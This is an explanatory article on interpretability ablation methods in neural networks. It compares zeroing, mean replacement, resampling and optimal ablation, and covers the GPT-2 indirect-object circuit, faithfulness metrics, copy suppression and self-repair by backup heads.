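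Training can also give registers a different role. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a vision model that uses registers to collect and exchange information across several images, and this information proved useful in later applications. The DINO result therefore may not hold for every model with registers.

Parodi and colleagues also argue that registers keep patch features from depending on CLS. Zeroing CLS lowered segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7% in the smaller DINOv2 without registers, but by less than 1 point in the models with registers. Their own warning about zeroing applies here, so the large drop may partly reflect how unusual a zero vector is.

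### When the average does more damage than zero

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had earlier found the opposite in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They studied convolutional networks, which detect visual patterns by sliding small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly its pattern is present at each location. The researchers disabled more and more feature maps in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Fixing the maps at their means did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero, so they used zeroing in all their other experiments.

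They warn in an appendix that inserting a value the unit rarely takes would probably hurt performance drastically, but they don't explain why the mean was worse than zero. The average squared change is smaller under mean replacement than under zeroing, so the size of the change cannot be the reason. In a linear system, the smaller change would favour mean replacement.

A better explanation starts with these networks' use of ReLU units. Zero is a normal value for such a unit, and probably the most common one for many of them. The mean is positive, and the unit may seldom take that value. Morcos and colleagues also calculated a separate mean for each location in a feature map. A real map might have a few strong responses surrounded by zeros, while the averaged map has weak responses everywhere, a pattern that perhaps no photograph would produce.

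Mean replacement can do more damage than zeroing when many small outputs add up. Suppose a network has 5 units that detect cats and 20 that detect trucks. Each outputs 10 when its object is present, which happens in 10% of images, and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. The network chooses the class with the larger total. An experimenter disables 4 cat units and 15 truck units, then shows the network a cat. With zeroing, the remaining cat unit outputs 10 and the truck units output 0, so the answer is still correct. With mean replacement, cats score 10 + 4 = 14, but the 15 disabled truck units output 1 each, so trucks score 15 and the network answers "truck". Zeroing leaves a truck unit's output unchanged in images without trucks, while mean replacement raises it from 0 to 1.

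This explanation fits the result, but Morcos and colleagues did not test it. They could have done so by checking whether the gap between the two methods was largest for the units that were most often at zero.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) suggests an account that covers both this case and massive activations. It proposes that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Replacing the activation with any constant removes the neuron's information, and a constant far from the default also adds noise. For a ReLU unit that is usually silent, the default is zero and the mean is some distance from it. For a massive activation at the first token, the default is close to the mean and very far from zero.

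### Models in which zero and the mean nearly coincide

If a component's mean is close to zero, it hardly matters whether researchers set the component to zero or to its mean. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, report a result that at first looks like strong evidence that the two methods agree. In seven language models, they located the 1% of residual-stream entries that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. They disabled these entries and tested whether the models still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

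For each model, they correlated the drops in accuracy under zeroing with those under mean replacement across the 67 phenomena. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

However, the researchers calculated a single average for each phenomenon, over all entries in all layers, and inserted it everywhere instead of using each entry's own average. In the five models with high correlations, this number had a magnitude of only about 0.0001 or 0.00001. Replacing an activation with such a small number is practically the same as zeroing it, even if that entry's own average is 50, so the high correlations were almost guaranteed. GPT-2 XL is more informative because its average was often significantly above or below zero, and there the two methods differed considerably in which phenomena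 they harmed most.

Mean replacement also narrowed the gap in accuracy loss between selected and random entries, from about 6 percentage points to about 2. Zeroing the selected entries lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for randomly chosen ones. With mean replacement, the losses were 7.88 and 5.82 points. Most of the extra damage from random entries probably came from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, since the two methods gave nearly identical results in the other five models.

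*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found the same effect when disabling a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, rather than its activations. Replacing weights with the average of their whole matrix was almost the same as zeroing them, with a median difference of 0.008 on a logarithmic scale of how far the model's predictions shifted. Averages over single rows and columns differed more from zeroing, by 0.070 and 0.190. Broader averages are closer to zero because more of the positive and negative values cancel out.

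Pochinkov and colleagues looked for the replacement that does the least damage. They proposed peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value, found by sorting its activations into narrow bins and choosing the fullest one. The mean of a bimodal neuron can fall in the empty gap between its two clusters of values, and peak ablation avoids this. They compared peak ablation with zeroing, mean replacement and resampling by disabling random neurons inside attention heads in three language models and one vision transformer.

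Mistral 7B normally predicted 60.1% of tokens correctly. With half of these neurons disabled, its accuracy was 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean replacement and 48.0% under zeroing. The three methods differ little because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Resampling gave only 17.9% to 27.0%, but the substitute activations came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, which are much less closely matched than the prompt pairs Heimersheim and Nanda recommend.

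No method did the least damage in every case. In the vision transformer with half the neurons disabled, peak ablation, mean replacement and zeroing were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, peak ablation was best with 50% disabled, at 52.6% accuracy against 48.7% for zeroing. With 90% disabled, zeroing did better than peak ablation, at 11.2% against 6.4%. When damage was measured by prediction loss instead of accuracy, resampling from random tokens did the least at 90%.

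## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 under different replacements

Pochinkov and colleagues disabled neurons at random, but researchers more often want to identify the components that perform a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified them for a task in which GPT-2 small has to choose between two people's names. Others have since retested this set of components with several kinds of replacement, and its score changes with the kind used.

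### The task and the heads behind it

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference between the correct name and the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

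A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out roughly this procedure. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply a similar signal, with help from heads that copy information from each token to the next. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this record and reduce the name mover heads' attention to John. The name mover heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely and backup heads that take over when the name movers fail.

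This account can also be tested without changing the model's activations. If the model discards whichever name occurs twice, it should make more errors on a text that repeats both names. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, this happened in only 0.4% of cases.

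### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

A circuit is a set of connected components thought to be responsible for a behaviour. Researchers can remove a circuit by replacing its activations, which tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. They can also isolate it by replacing all other activations, which tests whether it is sufficient.

The results can support different conclusions. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Removal alone would make the heads that normally write the answer look almost irrelevant.

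Researchers usually score an isolated circuit by its faithfulness, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, or 87%. They first tried zeroing the heads outside the circuit, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as an implicit constant. They therefore replaced those heads' outputs with their means instead.

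The averages came from prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Every original prompt repeats a name, so an average over those prompts would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice. Each template had its own average, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

Wang and colleagues replaced only attention heads, so the 87% measures what the 26 heads can do with every MLP intact. They found that most individual MLPs were dispensable, but the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first.

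A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is complete. If a model has two separate paths that each produce the right answer, either path alone is perfectly faithful. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compared the damage:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. If C includes everything the model uses, removing K should lower F equally in C and in the full model. The differences between the two were small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst cases found differences of up to 3.09, close to the full model's original F of 3.56.

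Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the opposing heads. It was more faithful than the larger circuit, since its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger one, but it was easier to prove incomplete.

### How the score changes with the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the isolation test with small changes to the procedure. The first change was to what they replaced. A head sends its output to many later components, and each of these connections is called an edge. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges, but they tested it by replacing the whole output of each head outside it. This left intact some edges between heads in the circuit that their description did not include.

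When Miller and colleagues replaced individual edges and kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They found this concerning because this version of the test matches the proposed circuit most closely.

Resampling from the three-name prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them, but the difference was statistically significant only when whole heads were replaced. In a linear system the two methods would give the same score on average, so the difference is a sign of nonlinearity.

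Faithfulness also rose with the number of prompts in the average. Averaging over one prompt is the same as resampling. With n independent prompts, the inserted value still varies around the true mean with variance σ²/n, so a small sample can favour particular names. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per template.

The circuit's final score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave their circuit a substantially higher score.

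Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. So the circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on individual prompts.

The choice between mean replacement and resampling had its largest effect on another circuit. Pythia 2.8B, a research language model, completes "Phil Simms plays the sport of" with "football". Other researchers had proposed a circuit for recalling such facts and scored it by how often the correct sport had the highest logit out of football, basketball and baseball. When Miller and colleagues isolated this circuit with resampling instead of mean replacement, its score fell to 0%.

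Replacing all the model's activations with averages gave a score of about 33%, which is what guessing among three sports would give. A score of 0% therefore can't result from missing information alone. When the model scored 0%, each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete who played a different sport, so it inserted evidence for a wrong answer that outweighed the circuit's evidence for the right one.

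The original claim was about where the model recalls the fact, and the result doesn't refute it. When Miller and colleagues removed the circuit instead of isolating it, both kinds of replacement destroyed performance.

### A constant chosen to do the least damage

The wrong sport is an example of spoofing, the insertion of false information, which Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to minimise. The constant it inserts is

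a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal prediction on a random prompt X from the task, and M(X, a) is its prediction when the component is fixed at a. L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second prediction's probabilities are from the first's and is zero when they are identical. E is the average over prompts. In practice, Li and Janson start a at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

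Li and Janson justify this measure by asking how well the model could have done on the task without the component's information. Any replacement that ignores the current prompt, such as zeroing, mean replacement or resampling from an unrelated prompt, removes all of that information. If g(a) is the average loss when the component is fixed at a, then a replacement that draws its values at random has an expected loss equal to the average of g over those values, which cannot be lower than the minimum, g(a*). If another method does more damage than a*, the excess can't be due to lost information, because a* contains no information about the prompt either. They attribute all of the excess to spoofing.

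A small example shows how large the excess can be. Suppose a task has two equally common prompts with different answers, and only one component distinguishes them. The model gives the right answer a probability of 99%. Replacing the component's output with a constant that leaves each answer at 50% produces a loss of about 0.64. Resampling inserts the correct value half the time, with no loss, and the wrong value otherwise, with a loss of about 4.50. The average loss is 2.25, so the component looks three and a half times as important under resampling, although both methods remove the same information.

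If the model's output is a linear function of the activation and the loss is the squared error, the best constant to replace the activation with is its mean. Optimal ablation therefore extends mean replacement to nonlinear models.

Li and Janson compared six methods on the indirect-object task, replacing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. Two of the methods used matched prompts, which repeat the original sentence with different random names.

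| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with matched resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling from any prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over matched prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched resampling | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
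| Optimal ablation | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant. Resampling from any prompt did nearly six times as much, and mean replacement did three times as much. Li and Janson did not zero components at the first token, so the loss of a large constant at that position does not explain the result.

Zeroing also ranked the components quite differently from matched resampling. Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method, came closest to the matched-resampling ranking. They take this as support for optimal ablation, because matched prompts avoid much of the conflicting information that other replacements insert.

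The methods in the last two rows of the table give nearly the same result for the median component, but the average loss is more than eight times as high under matched resampling. They must therefore differ mainly on components with large effects, which are the ones researchers care about most. Either matched resampling exaggerates the role of these components by inserting the wrong names, or the tuned constant understates it.

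Li and Janson acknowledge the second possibility, that a tuned constant may activate a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task. Suppose a component normally supplies the answer, and a second path could also supply it but stays inactive unless the component takes some unusual value. Tuning would find this value and activate the second path, and the component would look unimportant. Li and Janson reply that a model is unlikely to contain many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because they would waste capacity. But the backup heads in this circuit show that the model has some spare capacity for the task. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform the task without a component, which can differ from how much the model normally depends on that component.

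The concern is greater when researchers isolate a circuit, because they tune constants for many components at once. Li and Janson used one constant per component instead of one per edge, partly because more constants might add to the model's computing capacity. For circuits with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than matched resampling, 62% lower than mean replacement and 88% lower than ordinary resampling.

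Li and Janson also searched for circuits with a lower loss than the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower under optimal ablation, while even smaller circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower under the other methods. Li and Janson argue that a circuit built on detailed understanding should be close to the best, so the method under which it scores highly is probably the better one. This argument assumes that the handmade circuit is largely right, which the score is supposed to test.

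### Whether there is one right replacement

Miller and colleagues conclude instead from the disagreements that the prompts and the choice of replacement together define the task. To complete the sentence about Mary and John, the model has to determine that a name should come next, and then which name. Zeroing removes the information needed for both steps, so a circuit that passes the test must perform both. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

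They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer whose weights researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position in a sequence of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters up to and including that position that are x. For "y, x, z, x, w" the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. Calculating these proportions requires each letter's position, and one edge carries only that information. Zeroing this edge destroys the calculation, but resampling it changes nothing because positions are the same in every sequence. The edge therefore counts as part of the circuit only under zeroing.

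An earlier study had overlooked this difference. It tested three automatic, resampling-based methods for finding circuits against a reference circuit defined by zeroing, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuit by resampling and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

This explains why two careful researchers can find different circuits for the same prompts, but it doesn't justify every replacement. Zeroing may be a poor way to investigate the broader question, since it can disrupt the model by removing a constant that later layers depend on. Substituting an average over ordinary text would remove much of the same information about the task with less risk of that disruption. Some of the differences Miller and colleagues found, such as those due to the number of prompts in the average, don't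 reflect any question researchers meant to ask.

### An induction feature in Gemma-2-2B

In May 2026 an independent researcher described on a forum how changing the replacement had overturned a nearly finished result. The researcher had trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and looked for features that respond to repetition. The test used 2,000 artificial sequences in which two tokens, A and B, appear together and A later appears again. One feature in particular seemed to detect the second occurrence of a word or phrase.

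To find out which head drives this feature, the researcher zeroed the heads in layer 12 one at a time. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's strength by 57%, while zeroing head 6, which mattered most for the model's accuracy on the sequences, reduced it by only 12%. These results suggested a simple circuit of one head and one feature. When the researcher instead replaced each head's output with its average over the same sequences, the feature became 7% stronger for head 3 and 1% stronger for head 6, and no head in the layer appeared to drive it.

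The researcher attributed the 57% to the abnormal state that zeroing creates. Another explanation is that the average preserved the relevant signal. Every test sequence contained a repetition, so a head that signals repetition in the same way each time would still do so when set to its average. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over prompts without a repeated name. The problem would apply here if the average came mainly from the positions where the repetition occurs. Averaging over sequences without repetitions could help separate the two explanations.

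The study covers one layer of one model and one size of SAE, and the effect sizes come from a single run. The researcher did not try resampling or test the circuit on natural text. The two replacements did not always give different results. Replacing head 6 by either method reduced another feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, by about 30%.

### Circuits for six tasks in newer models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found much closer agreement between zeroing and mean replacement. This 2026 study examined circuits for six tasks, including indirect object identification, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It tested whether the same components recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does (specificity).

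Two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, used gradients to estimate the importance of every component on each of 1,000 examples. The top 10% of components formed the circuit for that example, and the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task. In the table below, reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit minus the average fall after removing other tasks' circuits.

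| Type of circuit | Median reuse | Specificity gap, zeroing | Specificity gap, mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs are consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. For example, removing the addition circuit may reduce accuracy on science questions roughly as much as removing the science circuit. Circuits made of single neurons are specific, but few of their neurons recur from example to example. Both patterns hold whether components are zeroed or replaced with their mean. For heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks.

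This agreement is compatible with the much larger differences that Li and Janson found. They replaced one component at a time and measured small changes in the model's probabilities, whereas the newer study removed many components together, often including whole MLPs, and measured accuracy. Removing that much can make the model fail whichever replacement is used. The 0.97 also comes from comparing total damage across combinations of tasks and circuits, so it doesn't show that the two methods would rank individual heads the same way.

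The method used to find the circuit made a larger difference. EAP-IG and RelP found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

The lack of specificity may not extend to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, which contains only attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared were MLPs. Still, Wang and colleagues' tests of faithfulness and completeness cannot show whether the circuit's 26 heads are specific to choosing names.

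### Checks on the code, the score and the controls

An experimenter can choose a suitable replacement and still apply it to the wrong quantity. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (October 2026) describes such an error in an existing program for zeroing heads in GPT-2. Each head produces its own short vector. The model joins these vectors into one and multiplies it by a matrix, which mixes them into a single update to the residual stream. To remove a head, the program has to zero that head's vector before the mixing. Instead, it zeroed a block of the same size in the update, where every entry could contain contributions from all the heads.

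For example, suppose one head outputs 3 and another outputs 5, and the matrix turns them into their sum and difference, 8 and −2. Zeroing the second head's output before the mixing removes only that head and gives 3 and 3. Zeroing the second entry after the mixing gives 8 and 0, which keeps part of the second head's contribution and removes part of the first's.

When GPT-2 small had to copy a repeated sequence of words, the effects measured by the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of 0.057 across its 144 heads. None of the five heads that looked most important under one method were in the top five under the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty method still changes the model's predictions, so an experimenter would not see a lack of effect that could reveal the error.

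The choice of score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small's accuracy on arithmetic was already zero, so it could not fall. The model copied almost perfectly, and zeroing a head might make it much less confident without changing its first choice. The study therefore measured the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, which can change in both cases. The same problem may affect one result in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy unchanged, but all five models had started at 100%, so a weaker preference for the right name could have gone unnoticed.

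Controls show whether the chosen heads matter more than others. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability on new copying examples by 0.412 on average, which reduces a probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The same-layer comparison is important because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where damage might affect everything that follows.

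These controls support the claim that the five heads matter for copying, but not that they are specific to copying. Zeroing them harmed copying by 0.139 more than it harmed arithmetic, and random sets of heads matched or exceeded this difference about 8% of the time. In a larger run the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched it about 27% of the time. In DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads passed this specificity test. All these comparisons used zeroing, so they do not show whether the same heads would stand out under mean replacement or resampling.

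## Attention heads that oppose the answer and heads that take over

Removing a component can be misleading about its function, even with a well-chosen replacement value. In the indirect-object circuit, some heads make the correct name less likely, so the model scores better without them. When the name movers are removed, backup heads make up for most of the loss.

### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

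Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the correct name, as name movers do, but lower its logit. They called these heads negative name movers. One of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), looks like a defect if judged by this task alone.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text and named the behavior copy suppression. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 detects this prediction in the residual stream, attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary" by copying, and head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" even though it is the correct answer.

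They first tested this account on the head's weights, which determine where it attends and which logits it then changes. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, predicting a token made the head attend more strongly to that token than to any other. For 84.7%, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose logits fell most.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They compared the damage with that of replacing the head's whole direct output with its mean:

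effect explained = 1 − D(partial removal) / D(full removal)

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal predictions. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does.

On ordinary text, the head lowers the model's average loss and restrains overconfidence. Without the head's direct output, the model went from overconfident to underconfident. A better score after removal therefore shows that a head opposes the answer on those prompts, but the head may still be useful to the model elsewhere.

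### Opposition across a whole model

Large models contain far more opposition than two heads can produce. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) calculated how much each neuron, and each entry of each attention head's output, adds to or subtracts from the logit of the predicted token. Across 18 models, the negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net total. For example, if the net total is 10, the positive contributions sum to 80 and the negative ones to −70.

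In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, a median of 53 out of 46,080 such components accounted for 90% of the net total. Oskin removed the components identified this way, then kept only those and replaced the rest.

| Replacement | Prediction changes when the identified components are removed | Prediction survives when only they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 81% | 33% |
| Mean replacement | 74% | 5% |
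| Resampling | 75% | 3% |

The choice of replacement hardly affects the removal test, because a large positive contribution disappears in every case, but it strongly affects the isolation test. Zeroing everything else also deletes the −70 contribution, so the predicted token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. Oskin therefore considers zeroing the least informative of the three replacements and the one that gives the most favorable results.

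The 3% is also an imperfect measure of the identified components, because under resampling tens of thousands of components carry content from other inputs and may jointly support a different token. Something similar happened when Miller and colleagues isolated the sports circuit and its score fell to 0%.

A separate search suggests that small sets of components can be sufficient even when the rest are not zeroed. Oskin looked for sets that preserve the prediction when everything else at that one position is replaced. The median set had 16 components when the rest were zeroed, and 18 when they were replaced with a linear estimate of what each layer normally passes on. Because the search checks every candidate set against the known answer, it shows that such sets exist, but not that the model normally relies on them.

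Most of the opposition does not seem to target particular tokens. Oskin looked for components that suppress a specific rival to the predicted token and found none. This doesn't contradict the account of head 10.7, which acts on tokens that have already appeared in the text, because Oskin's test did not require the rival token to have appeared.

### Direct and total effect

The direct effect of an intervention is the change in the score when all later components keep their normal outputs. The total effect is the change when they recompute from the altered residual stream. Removing a head and running the rest of the model measures the total effect. The difference between the total and direct effects is the later components' response, and it counts as self-repair when it offsets the direct effect.

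In the following invented example, an experimenter removes head H, which supplies most of a logit difference.

| Source of the logit difference | Normal | H removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head H | 3.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Opposing head | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The direct effect is −3 and the total effect is −0.5, so the later heads compensate for 83% of H's lost contribution. The backup head accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 recovered, and the opposing head accounts for the other 1.0 because it has less to oppose. Someone who saw only the total effect would conclude that H matters little, although it supplies 3.0 of the original 3.5.

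GPT-2 small behaves much like this. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. That is only about half of the rise, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

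The negative heads also help compensate when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and added up the changes in the direct contributions of all later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend more to that name and backup heads attend less to it. Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes raise the score.

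The two types also seem to respond to different signals. McDougall and colleagues found that the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the correct name's logit had some influence on the negative heads but little on most backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a related difference in Pythia-410M. When the output of certain retrieval heads was blocked from directly reaching selected later heads but left in place elsewhere, the heads that suppress copying became less negative, but the backup heads did not increase their contribution as they had when the retrieval heads were fully removed.

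Testing heads one at a time can miss a backup head, because removing it changes little while the name movers still work. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect with and without the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew when the name movers were removed. This ranking identified the known backup heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665.

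When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much, the backup heads no longer stood out, and the score fell to 0.40. The method is less precise outside this circuit. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

### Self-repair in other models

*The Hydra Effect* describes compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. The experimenters removed whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The experimenters had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer could also disrupt later ones.

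In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads develop because dropout randomly zeroes components during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. *The Hydra Effect* speculates that training might sometimes break components by accident, which would favour models that keep working without them, but does not test this.

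Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether models compensate for the loss of a single head on ordinary text. They resampled heads one at a time in several model families, using up to a million tokens of text, and examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

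They argue that searches for circuits can often still work despite this, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that even a reduced effect stands out. Heads of borderline importance are more likely to be misclassified. The effect is also reduced when many small components are removed together. In Oskin's model, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the removed components' combined direct contributions.

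### Compensation from normalisation

Part of this compensation needs no later head or neuron. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number S, which falls to S' if removing a head shortens the stream. All the remaining contributions then grow. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change in the correct token's logit as

change = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × direct effect

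Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect of removing the head is −0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the direct effect.

Replacing the output of a head with a large direct effect tends to shorten the residual stream, because that output often points in roughly the same direction as the outputs of other components that support the same token. For one head in Pythia-160M, the LayerNorm divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean replacement and all of them under zeroing. Zeroing a head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token, and no later head or neuron could have caused this.

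Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Individual neurons account for some of the rest. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron in the final MLP offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, the neurons involved differed widely between prompts.

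Normalisation does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisors at their normal values, the backup heads retained about 80% of the growth in their effects. Other heads' effects grew less than before, so the backups became easier to identify, and the identification score rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

### What reversing a head would add

The size of the change from negating an opposing head may add little to what removal shows, because a linear response would only double the effect. Negation would be more useful as a test of what the head writes. A negated head 10.7 should promote whichever token it attends to, so it should act like a name mover in the indirect-object task and make "love" more likely after "All's fair in love and". Adding a random vector of the same size should have neither effect.

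The increase would probably be less than double, because the model's other negative head, 11.10, also suppresses copying. McDougall and colleagues found that head 11.10 often compensates when head 10.7 is removed, and it should suppress a name even more if head 10.7 starts promoting that name. None of the studies discussed here negated an opposing head's own output, so these predictions are untested. In a loosely related experiment, Rushing and Nanda multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the same head's input. In one head of GPT-2 Medium, this lowered the head's direct effect, and larger multipliers lowered it more. The experiment tested how the head responds to its own signal, so it doesn't show what reversing the head's output would do.

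For a head with a backup, negation could reveal how the compensation works. Later components might respond in proportion to the change, or they might already have responded fully when the head reached zero. Removal cannot distinguish these possibilities because it tests only one value. In the invented example, negation changes H's contribution from 3 to −3:

| Response of the later heads | Backup head | Opposing head | Total score | Total effect |
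|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Complete once H is at zero | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −3.5 |

If the response is proportional to the change in H, negating H has exactly twice the effect of removing it, and H still looks unimportant. If the response is already complete when H's output is zero, the additional 3 points of damage from negation reach the output in full, and negation has seven times the effect of removal. An experimenter could then see that H contributes much more to the score than removal suggested.

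*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that the suppression of copying fell almost to zero as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one by one, leaving almost nothing for the suppressing heads to release.

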